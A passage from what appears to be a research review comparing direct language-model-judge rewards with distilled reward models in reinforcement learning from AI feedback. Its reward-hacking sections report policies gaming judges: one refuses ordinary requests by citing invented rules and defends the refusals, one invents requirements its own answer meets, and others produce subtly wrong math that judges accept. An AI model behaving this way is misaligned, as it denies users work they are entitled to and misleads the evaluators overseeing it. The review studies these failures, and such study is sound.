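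These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of scoring. He and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each order of the answers and averaged the two results, so a judge that picks the first answer both times counts as half right. Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities across both orders before deciding which answer it preferred, which can recover a real preference hidden by position bias. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute all of the direct reward's lead to the absence of a reward model.

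The distilled policy could also have been stronger. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained only distilled policies, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, and changed the pairs used to train the reward model. They started with easy pairs, made by prompting a model for one good answer and one bad one, then used pairs of medium difficulty, and finally ordinary pairs of random answers. Only the random pairs needed labels from the judge, and the total number of pairs stayed the same. On summarization, as judged by GPT-4o, the win rate over the base model rose from 80% with the conventional method to 88% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, and from 85% to 92% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. When they gave the Gemma reward model the same pairs in reverse order, hardest first, the win rate fell to 75%.

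Better training pairs produced gains of seven or eight points, as large as the six points in the Google experiment, though the evaluators and models differ. Whether direct rewards beat distilled ones therefore depends on how much effort went into the reward model and the direct reward. Lee and colleagues ran their direct reward with a simple prompt and their weakest judge.

### Online preferences against a reward model

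The most lopsided result in favor of querying the judge during training comes from Guo and colleagues. They also trained PaLM 2 XS to summarize Reddit posts, but with PaLM 2 L as the judge. Three human raters scored summaries from four policies on a 1-to-5 scale and picked the best. One policy was trained with online DPO, in which the judge chose the better answer in each fresh pair. Another was trained with ordinary DPO on stored pairs labeled by humans. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning, one using a reward model built from AI labels (RLAIF) and the other using one built from human labels (RLHF).

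| Policy | Share of comparisons in which raters preferred it |
|---|---|
| Online DPO with the judge | 58% |
| DPO on stored human preferences | 7% |
| RLHF | 6% |
| RLAIF (distilled reward) | 3% |
| Tie | 26% |

The 3% for the distilled reward exaggerates how badly it did, because only first places counted and a policy that always came second would score zero. When Google's Gemini Pro compared the policies two at a time, online DPO beat RLAIF on 82% of posts, which is still far more than the 60% in the matched comparison.

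However, the training algorithm changed along with the source of the reward, and the algorithm alone can make a large difference. He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on scores from one judge, Qwen2-72B, and varied the algorithm. On summarization, GPT-4 Turbo judged the win rate over the starting policy to be 66% with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a value model. The win rate was 80% with RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. It was 98% with their own method, direct advantage regression, which imitates the policy's own answers and gives exponentially more weight to those with a higher advantage. Some of that spread may be due to length, since the summaries averaged 146 characters with PPO and 250 with the new method. But the win rates differed by 32 points with the same judge and the same kind of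 score, so one can infer little about rewards from a comparison that also changes the algorithm.

Guo and colleagues ran a control that removes most of this problem. They trained another policy by online DPO, but used the RLAIF reward model to choose the winner of each pair. This policy beat the RLAIF policy, so the algorithm explains part of the gap. But it won less than 30% of the time against the policy trained by online DPO with the judge, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator. These two policies used the same loss and learned from choices within fresh pairs, but one policy's choices came from PaLM 2 L and the other's came from a reward model trained on PaLM 2 L's labels.

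This control is better evidence for direct rewards than the four-way contest, and in one respect it is better than the matched comparison, because the judge compared pairs in both cases. But Guo and colleagues followed the earlier Google training procedure, which built reward models on PaLM 2 XS, so the reward model was probably much smaller than the judge. It could have lost because it was less capable, even if it never went stale. The result also depends on a language model evaluator that agreed with people on 69% of summary pairs in a separate test, and online DPO with the judge produced much longer answers than the other methods. Human raters scored online DPO's summaries above those of the RLAIF policy at equal lengths, but that comparison did not include the control.

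A model trained to judge can be a good substitute for a large prompted one. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter judge trained for the task, whose choices between pairs of responses were used to train a policy with DPO. That policy had an average evaluation score of 7.79, against 7.68 for a policy trained on GPT-4o's choices. The difference is small, and neither policy was trained with a reward model that outputs a number. But the result suggests that the effect of replacing a large prompted judge depends partly on the size and training of its substitute.

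### How good the judge has to be

Guo and colleagues then repeated online DPO with smaller judges and compared the resulting policies with the same RLAIF policy, whose reward model had been trained on the large judge's labels.

| Judge used for online DPO | Win rate against the starting policy | Win rate against RLAIF from the large judge |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82% | 41% |
| PaLM 2 S | 87% | 52% |
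| PaLM 2 L | 95% | 82% |

All of these figures come from Gemini Pro. Every judge improved the policy, but the smallest improved it less than a reward model distilled from the largest judge did. The middle-sized judge roughly matched that reward model. Judge size also had a large effect on human ratings of quality, which averaged 3.41 out of 5 for the policy trained with the smallest judge and 3.95 for the one trained with the largest.

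This result favors the distilled reward for a developer who can label a dataset once with a large judge but can afford to query only a small one during training. Lee and colleagues' results favor the small judge instead. On the same task, with a policy of the same size, using the small judge directly did slightly better than using the reward model distilled from the large judge (win rates of 74% and 71% over the starting policy).

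The format of the judgments may explain the contradiction. The small judge did well when Lee and colleagues had it score one summary at a time, but badly when Guo and colleagues had it choose between two, a format in which position bias is severe. This would make sense if a good part of the direct reward's lead in the matched comparison came from scoring instead of comparing. The explanation is only likely, because the studies also used different algorithms and evaluators.

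Whether the judge gives choices or scores seems to matter less when the judge is strong. He et al. used Qwen2-72B to train policies with online DPO on its choices and with RLOO on its scores. On summarization, the policy beat its starting point 78% of the time with DPO and 80% with RLOO. The figures were 90% and 88% on helpfulness, and 84% and 85% on harmlessness. Both methods used the judge directly, without training a reward model on its labels. Learning from scores took three to five times fewer judgments than learning from choices, although the algorithms also differed. DPO's helpfulness figure may be inflated by length, because its answers averaged 654 characters, compared with 379 for RLOO.

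### Fresh feedback without a reward model

Guo and colleagues also had people compare a policy trained online with one trained on stored pairs. Neither policy used a reward model, and the labels on the stored pairs came from people.

| Task and loss | Raters preferred online | Raters preferred stored pairs | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, DPO | 64% | 8% | 29% |
| Summarization, IPO | 65% | 4% | 31% |
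| Summarization, SLiC | 71% | 2% | 27% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60% | 4% | 36% |

The judge's labels on the policy's current answers were thus more useful for training than people's labels on older answers. Consistent with this, the win rate of DPO on stored pairs dropped sharply around step 3,500 in the summarization runs, while online DPO's win rate kept rising.

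The results show that a policy does better when it learns from its own current answers. A policy trained on a reward model's scores also does this, so the results don't count against distilled rewards. They don't measure how much is lost when a reward model scores those answers in place of the judge.

### A comparison in which both rewards failed

In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) tried both rewards on moral reasoning. They used ETHICS, a benchmark of short, human-labelled scenarios that covers five approaches to ethics, such as justice and utilitarianism. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, an older Google model, on labelled scenarios, then used PPO to train a separate policy for each approach to ethics.

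The two rewards came from different judges. The distilled reward came from 410-million-parameter reward models trained on Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices between pairs of written justifications. The direct reward was the score that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS gave the policy's justifications. The direct runs also used all of the training data for reinforcement learning, while the distilled runs used some of it for earlier stages.

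Averaged over the five approaches, accuracy was 50.0% for the original model and 69.6% after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then wiped out the gain, leaving 50.5% with the distilled reward and 50.0% with the direct one. The distilled reward was ahead on three approaches and the direct reward on two, never by more than 2.5 points. (The paper's text counts justice as a win for the direct reward, but its own figures are 59.5% for distilled and 57.0% for direct.)

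Both rewards gave scores between 0 and 0.3 even to good justifications, and the policies went back to generic answers. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues attribute this to the policy, which they think was too weak to reach the standard needed to score well. Low scores alone shouldn't cause the return to generic answers, since the baseline in the update removes any constant shift. A narrow range of scores is a more likely cause, because it gives the policy little signal for distinguishing good answers from bad.

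Some of the reward models were also faulty. The one for justice should have ranked Gemini's justifications above Llama 2's, but did so on only 6% of test pairs, and the one for virtue ethics did so on 29%. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues report the reverse figures, 94% and 71%, arguing that the justifications labelled worse were more detailed. The near-tie is no evidence that the two methods are equally good, because the judges differed, some reward models' rankings mostly went against their labels, and there was a collapse on both sides.

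### A comparison the reward model narrowly won

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, report a smaller difference between the two methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write Chinese greetings, using GRPO with each reward. The reward model's training data was 7,896 pairs labeled by a group of language model agents. One agent argued for a greeting, another argued against it, a third reached a verdict, and a fourth reviewed the verdict. The direct reward came from a single judge that returned 1 for a good greeting and 0 for a bad one. Wei and colleagues had refined its prompt by testing it on bad greetings written to fool the judge.

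The judges therefore differed, but they were about equally accurate. On 2,000 greetings sorted by how often users had clicked on and copied them, the group of agents was right 87.6% of the time and the single judge 85.5%. The single judge was more lenient. Its figures imply it accepted about 27% of the poor greetings, compared with 13% for the group.

| Training | Common occasions | Less common occasions |
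|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then distilled reward | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct reward | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Direct reward only | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Distilled reward only | did not converge | did not converge |

The figures are the shares of greetings that human experts rated as good. Wei and colleagues conclude that the direct reward gives better results, and its best run has the highest scores. The direct reward also worked without fine-tuning, where the reward model failed completely. But among the policies that started from the same fine-tuned model, those trained on the reward model scored higher on both kinds of occasion.

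The 1.6-point lead is too small to mean much. Every rate in the study is a multiple of 0.2%, which is consistent with experts having rated 500 greetings per policy, and with that many, a difference of this size is well within the range of chance. The automatic ratings are a little more informative. For the less common occasions, the judge that had supplied the direct reward accepted 90.6% of greetings from the policy trained on the reward model, which was built from other labels, and 89.0% from the policy trained on the judge's own verdicts. The second policy did slightly worse even though it was trained directly to win that judge's approval.

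Ties in the judge's verdicts could be the reason. After fine-tuning, the judge already accepted 92.6% of the policy's greetings for common occasions. If every prompt were equally easy, about 54% of groups of eight greetings would be all acceptances, which give GRPO no training signal. Before fine-tuning, the judge accepted 56%, and only about 1% of groups would have had identical verdicts. A reward model can still rank eight acceptable greetings, so its advantage would be largest after fine-tuning.

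## How accurately a trained reward model reproduces its judge

The accuracy of a reward model trained on a judge's labels can mean how often it agrees with the judge or how often it agrees with people. Agreement with the judge measures copying error. Agreement with people is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it is a poor measure of copying error. If a judge matches human preferences on 63% of pairs and the reward model matches them on 66% of the same pairs, the two could agree with each other on anywhere from 29% to 97% of those pairs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

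### Judges and copies against human preferences

Lee and colleagues measured the agreement with human preferences of both their judges and the reward models trained on the judges' labels.

| Task and judge | Judge | Reward model trained on its labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization, large judge, detailed prompt with written reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% |
| Summarization, large judge, plain prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% |
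| Summarization, small judge, detailed prompt with written reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% |
| Helpful dialogue, large judge | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue, large judge | 72.1% | 69.7% |

In two of the five rows, the reward model is more accurate than its judge. But the two columns come from different test sets, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable. Lee and colleagues tested the judges on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task from the training data, and for summarization they kept only pairs the human rater had been confident about. They tested the reward models on separate held-out pairs and mention no such filter for them. Pairs that people find clear-cut are probably easier for a judge too, so the summarization rows probably overstate the judges' accuracy relative to the reward models'.

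Where the reward model beat the judge, it probably faced the harder test, so its lead is likely to be real. The filter could explain the whole gap in the summarization results where it fell behind. The dialogue rows are a fairer comparison because they had no filter, and there the reward models scored only 1 to 2.5 points below the judge. Sampling error in the judge's scores alone is about 1.5 points in either direction.

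The small judge's row fits the prediction that a reward model averages out random mistakes. That judge chose based on the order of the summaries on more than half of pairs, and a reward model can't learn to do this because it never sees the order. The first two rows are harder to explain, since asking for detailed reasoning made the judge's labels more accurate but the reward model trained on them less accurate. This may be because written reasoning pushes the judge's probabilities toward 0 or 1, as Bai and colleagues observed, so the labels no longer show which pairs were close. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

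On summarization, a reward model trained on human labels reached 79.3% accuracy on the held-out pairs, which also had human labels. The best copy of the judge was within 1.5 points of that.

### Copies of one large judge

Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the judge itself. They trained small judges, all Qwen3 models, on about 164,000 scores from a large judge, gpt-oss-120b, and tested them on 738 further examples from the same collection. The large judge was also the gold standard for the test, so any disagreement with it counted as a copying error.

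They report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha is 1 when the raters' scores are identical and 0 when they are no closer than chance. Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The squared difference between two scores drawn at random then averages 8, so $D_e = 8$. If a reward model is always off from the judge by exactly one point, sometimes above and sometimes below, then $D_o = 1$ and alpha is $1 - 1/8 = 0.875$. Liu and colleagues multiply alpha by 100, so this reward model would get 87.5.

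| Model giving the scores | Agreement with the large judge |
|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, untrained | 41.7 |
| 14B, no reasoning, untrained, given rubrics | 60.9 |
| 14B, no reasoning, trained | 87.8 |
| 14B, no reasoning, trained, given rubrics | 89.7 |
| 4B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained to imitate the judge's reasoning | 85.9 |
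| 8B, reasoning, first trained to imitate the judge's reasoning | 89.3 |

The rubrics here are lists of criteria that the large judge wrote for each prompt.

Training raised the 14B model's alpha from 41.7 to 87.8, but part of that rise may matter less than it seems. Alpha penalizes a model for using the scale differently from the judge. In the example above, a model that always scored answers two points higher than the judge would get an alpha of only 0.6. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the two-point difference, so that model would train the policy just as well as the judge.

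Pairwise judging avoids this problem because the model has no scale to learn. Liu and colleagues also trained 8B models to choose the better of two answers, and counted how often their choice matched gpt-oss-120b's.

| 8B model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| Trained on the large judge's choices | 90.0% | 94.8% |

Training halved the disagreements without reasoning and removed about two thirds of them with reasoning. A reward model that agrees with its judge on 94.8% of pairs can be at most 5.2 percentage points less accurate than the judge, whichever labels are treated as correct, at least on pairs like these.

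All these copies write their verdicts as text. The ones without reasoning are the closest to a conventional reward model because they state a score or a choice immediately, but a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to output a number might match the judge somewhat better or worse. The study also has no human ratings of the answers, so it measures only whether the copies agree with the judge, not whether their verdicts are right.

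### Size, reasoning and the number of labels

A larger reward model reproduces its judge only slightly better. Increasing the size from 4B to 8B parameters raised agreement with the judge by 3.4 points for models trained to imitate the judge's reasoning and by 0.9 points for those that were not. The 8B model trained to imitate the reasoning agreed with the judge slightly more than a 14B model without reasoning.

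The length of the reasoning mattered more. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b reason at three levels of effort and trained an 8B copy on each. Agreement was 79.9 with about 43 tokens of reasoning per verdict, 86.0 with 200 tokens, and 89.3 with 982 tokens. The short-reasoning copy had fewer training examples (125,000 against roughly 165,000 for the other two), which may account for some of the difference.

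The judge's quality can matter more than any of this. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (Bao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat to label pairs of answers for helpfulness. Each judge first wrote its own answer to the prompt, then criticized the two candidates and picked one. It did this several times with the order swapped, and Bao and colleagues kept only the pairs with a clear majority. They then trained a reward model on each judge's labels, starting from the same 7B model each time.

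| Judge | Pairs kept, six votes | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 17,399 | 67.8% |
| 13B | 19,141 | 75.9% |
| 70B | 30,265 | 81.1% |

A small reward model can evidently learn much of what distinguishes the labels of a judge ten times its size. The larger judges also voted more consistently, which left more pairs to train on, so the table combines the effects of a larger judge and more training pairs. The number of pairs probably matters less. With four votes instead of six, the 70B judge yielded 27,371 pairs, about a tenth fewer, and the reward model lost only 0.4 points.

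Removing noisy labels improved accuracy far more than adding labels did. When Bao and colleagues left out the voting, the accuracy of the reward model trained on the 13B judge's labels fell from 80.0% to 64.8% on helpfulness, measured against GPT-4's preferences. On about 53% of helpfulness pairs, that judge picked the same position after the two answers were swapped. Because both answers came from the same model, labels that follow position should act as random noise, which averages out given enough data. Here the averaging seems to have been far from complete, even with a pool of 45,000 prompts. Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, turns most such labels into harmless near-ties.

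Neither study trained reward models on increasingly large samples of the same judge's labels and plotted their agreement with the judge, which would be the simplest way to find out how many labels are enough.

### Accuracy as the policy changes

The accuracy figures so far were measured on answers like those in the training data. Liu and colleagues' test answers, for example, came from the same pool of models as their training answers, and none came from the policies that the reward models would later score. If reward models become outdated as the policy changes, their accuracy should fall on the current policy's answers.

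Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tracked a reward model's accuracy in a toy problem as the policy trained. The "answers" were points in a square, the true reward was a bumpy surface over it, and the reward model was a tiny network trained on points drawn from the starting policy. At regular intervals, they drew pairs of points from the current policy and checked whether the reward model ranked them as the true reward did. Accuracy was high at first and dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell.

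Their explanation depends on the reward model being too simple to match the true reward everywhere. Training finds the best fit for the answers in the training data, but a different fit would be best for other answers, so more labels on the same kind of answers don't help. A larger reward model trained on more varied answers should be less likely to become inaccurate as the answers it scores change.

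The proposed remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to the pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. This is a standard statistical correction called importance weighting. In the toy problem, it restored the reward model's accuracy near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal.

For language models, the paper's evidence is less direct because it comes from the trained policies' win rates. In the experiment most like ordinary AI feedback, GPT-4.1 nano labeled the pairs and also judged the finished summaries. A 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 57.0% of the time when trained with one fixed reward model, and 70.4% of the time when the reward model was retrained twice during training.

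Two details count against attributing those 13 points to staleness. First, Ackermann and colleagues also moved the reference point of the KL penalty forward at each round, which gave the policy more freedom. In a separate run, scored by a large reward model, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without a new reward model. Second, to keep the weighting stable, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a trillion times likelier under the current policy counted only about 3% more than before. Retraining may have helped mainly because the second reward model made different mistakes from the first.

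*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) retrains the reward model on the policy's own answers without collecting new human preferences. One version generates artificial preference labels for those answers. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented that version, it did worse than plain training with a fixed reward model in three of four comparisons. Fresh answers seem to be of little use without trustworthy labels. A judge can supply the labels, and Bao and colleagues suggest having it do so during training, but they did not try it.

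The most dramatic disagreement between copies and their judge appeared in Liu and colleagues' training runs. Policies earned nearly the maximum score from copies that did not reason, while the judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave them lower scores.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a judge used directly as the reward on mathematics problems, where an answer key gives the truth. They trained a 1.7B policy for 100 steps and checked the reward on all 25,600 answers it wrote. One reward was the probability that a prompted 27B judge gave to "correct", adjusted by two numbers fitted beforehand on other models' answers. Its average stayed 9 to 13 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, with no sign of the judge becoming too generous. The average stayed 4 to 6 points below for a version of the same judge, built by the authors' company, with an output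 layer trained for making decisions.

That is to be expected if a judge that never learned from the policy's early answers can't become outdated as the policy changes. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and the experiment had no distilled reward model for comparison. A change in the prompts did make the company's judge overconfident. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were.

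The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that it is hard to tell during training when the policy has begun to exploit its reward model's errors without labeled examples of the kind of answer it is currently writing. Developers usually deal with an outdated reward model by collecting new preference labels after some training, which is slow and expensive with human raters. A language model judge makes this much easier, because a developer can have it label a few hundred new pairs at any point in training and compare its choices with the reward model's. If the two agreed on 90% of 400 pairs, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. This check would detect an outdated reward model, but not mistakes the reward model shares with the judge.

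### Test accuracy and the policy that results

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the reward model with the higher test accuracy produced the policy that human evaluators liked less. The reward model trained on labels from a plain prompt was right on 77.9% of held-out pairs, and the one trained on labels from a detailed prompt was right on 74.2%, yet evaluators preferred the policy from the detailed prompt 59% of the time. The judge's own labels were more accurate with the detailed prompt, so in this experiment label accuracy was a better guide to choosing a reward model than the reward model's test accuracy.

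This is only one pair of policies, but the same study contains other mismatches between reward model accuracy and policy quality. The reward models trained on the large and small judges' labels were 74.2% and 66.4% accurate, but their policies did not differ significantly. On harmless dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate than the one trained on the judge's labels (72.1% against 69.7%), but evaluators rated 76% of its policy's answers harmless, compared with 88% for the other policy.

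In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a copy's agreement with the judge also did not predict how policies trained with it would turn out. The 4B copy trained to imitate the judge's reasoning and the 8B copy trained by reinforcement learning alone had almost the same agreement, 85.9 and 86.0. Policies trained with the 4B copy came to score very highly with the large judge by deceiving it, while policies trained with the 8B copy collapsed. Policies trained with the 14B copy given rubrics also collapsed, even though that copy had the highest agreement, 89.7.

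One reason is that tests often use the wrong examples. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by the policies they produced. Reward models that were more accurate on RewardBench 2, a widely used public test, tended to produce worse policies. Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted policy quality much better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that a test built around individual users' preferences predicts the quality of personalized policies better than general tests do.

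How a reward model compares with a judge can depend heavily on the test. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared the plain 27B judge with an 8B reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. On RM-Bench, which consists of preference pairs like those the reward model was trained on, the reward model's probabilities had about a third of the judge's squared error. On single answers sampled from language models, which are what either would have to score as the reward in training, the two were equally good at telling correct from incorrect.

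The usual test, on pairs of answers, is also easier than the task in training. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models and prompted judges on pairs and on lists in which the best answer had to beat every other. GPT-4o was right on 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs but only 63.9% of the lists. If its errors were independent, it would be right on about 66% of lists with two rivals to beat ($0.815^2$). For groups of eight answers, as in much GRPO training, the best answer has seven rivals and the same calculation gives 24% ($0.815^7$).

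Zhou and colleagues examined how well test scores predict a reward model's success at picking among a policy's answers. The list test generally predicted it better than the pair test, and the first version of RewardBench predicted it poorly. They did no reinforcement learning, but *RewardBench 2* (2025) did. Its scores strongly predicted success at picking the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

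Even when a judge gets better at ranking the policy's own answers, the resulting policy may improve little. The company's trained judge in Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than the plain judge at every level of difficulty. When a group of eight contained a single correct answer, the trained judge put it first 59% of the time, against 52% for the plain judge. The resulting policies solved 76.8% and 75.5% of test problems, a difference within the noise. In 57% of the training groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so there was no correct answer to rank above a wrong one.

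## Which reward is exploited faster during training

Unlike the fixed answers in a test set, the answers scored during training come from the policy, which shifts toward whichever answers the reward overrates. To measure how fast this happens, experimenters train for a long time and regularly score the policy's answers with a gold-standard evaluator that the policy never trains on. If the training reward keeps rising while the gold-standard score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the reward.

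### The rise and fall of true quality

In the classic version of this experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI studied how far a policy can train against an imperfect reward model before it starts getting worse (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

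The small models' scores kept climbing, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the results well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in the large model's score over the starting policy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and starting policies. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much quality improves per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that benefit shrinks as $d$ grows. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$, and falls back to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance.

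With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at about 1.5 when the distance $d$ is 7.4, and falls to zero when $d$ reaches 20. If $\beta$ is 0.15 instead, the peak doubles to 3.0 and comes when $d$ is 20. Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while $\beta$ shrank as the model grew. A larger reward model therefore let the policy improve for longer before its gain declined.

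They attribute $\beta$ mostly to staleness, which means that the answers being scored are unlike any the reward model learned from. Assuming that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add across rounds, they calculate that retraining the reward model in $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the gain. In the example, four rounds would add about 2.0 at the first peak. They did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

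More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not help. At any given distance from the starting policy, the large model's score was the same with or without the penalty, so it had the same effect as stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a reward model.

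The small reward models were trained on labels from the large model, which also served as the gold standard. Using the large model directly as the reward would therefore have produced no hacking, by definition. The curve shows how a policy exploits the small models' errors in copying the large one, but not how it would exploit the large model's own mistakes, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

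### Training against copies of a large judge

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their small copies of gpt-oss-120b, again using the large judge as the gold standard. They trained three policies, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

| Source of the reward | What happened to the large judge's score |
|---|---|
| Copies without reasoning, 1.7B to 14B | Rose, then fell at every size |
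| 14B copy without reasoning, given rubrics | Same pattern |
| 14B copy without reasoning, with a KL penalty | Same pattern at all four penalty weights |
| 4B and 8B reasoning copies, trained by reinforcement learning only | Same pattern |
| 8B copy trained on the judge's short reasoning | Severe hacking |
| 8B copy trained on the judge's medium-length reasoning | Better, but below the copies trained on long reasoning |
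| 1.7B copy trained on the judge's long reasoning | Higher peak than without reasoning, then a decline |
| 4B and 8B copies trained on the judge's long reasoning | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, prompted but untrained | Improved only a little |

Most policies trained with the non-reasoning copies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from them, while the large judge gave the same answers lower scores. These copies had agreed closely with the judge on ordinary answers. The disagreement developed during training, as one would expect if a copy becomes less accurate as the policy changes. With larger copies, the judge's scores peaked higher and declined later, consistent with the earlier results from OpenAI.

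Policies trained with the copies that learned from the judge's long reasoning got high scores from the large judge by exploiting it. The large judge's score rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply. The Llama policy trained with the 4B copy had learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing invented rules, and to claim that its refusals were correct. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it wrote no essay, and gpt-oss-120b gave its answer a 9. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the about 100 answers they read, and rewording the large judge's prompt did not stop it.

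The exploit also worked on other judges. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just behind OpenAI's much stronger o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning copy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. One of its tricks was to invent requirements that its own answer met and the competing answer did not. Policies trained from the other two starting models did not score this high.

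The rising curve therefore doesn't show that these copies resisted hacking. The policies found weaknesses that the copies shared with the original judge, so the gold standard could no longer detect the hacking. People would presumably have scored the answers far lower. A policy trained directly on gpt-oss-120b's scores could probably learn the same tricks, since that judge rewards them, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

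The untrained Qwen3-4B was the only prompted judge used as a reward. Its scores for the policies soon rose, but gpt-oss-120b's scores rose little. This is weak evidence against prompted judges. The test favored the copies, because only they had been trained to agree with the evaluator. It also compared a 4-billion-parameter prompted judge with copies of a much larger one.

Another study weakens the case that written reasoning slows exploitation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares generative reward models that answer immediately with ones that reason first. When the reward model answered immediately, larger policies earned higher gold-standard ratings. When it reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest rating but began to decline around step 130, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the two smaller ones near the end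 of the run.

More capable policies may find a reasoning judge's weaknesses sooner, though the paper does not establish the cause. The OpenAI experiments showed no such effect. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak performance at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the larger one did not move away any faster. However, two sizes are too few to rule the effect out, and the reward models in those experiments were not reasoning models.

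### Prompted judges without a copy

A policy can exploit a prompted judge quickly, even though the judge can't become outdated by training on old answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Eight prompted judges, of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, supplied the rewards. Each judge received a problem and a solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was its calibrated probability that the solution was correct.

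| Judge and policy | Answers the judge accepted, start → step 150 | Correct answers, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, 0.5B policy | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.5B policy | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 0.5B policy | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0.5B policy | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 0.5B policy | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 1.5B policy | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

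Averaged over repeated runs, none of the 12 combinations of judge and policy gained more than four percentage points in accuracy at any checkpoint. To test whether the training recipe was the cause, Wang repeated it with actual correctness as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy then gained 5.4 points, so the judges had caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within the noise, so it might have learned little from any reward in so short a run.

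These policies wrote fluent solutions, not strange text, with a faulty set-up or an arithmetic mistake. In one accepted answer, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The strongest judge, Qwen2.5 7B, gave it a reward of 0.82 out of 1. Judges had accepted many such answers from the start, and training made the policies produce more of them.

Wang measured speed by the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted. On an adjusted scale, 0 is the judge's initial rate of acceptance and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer:

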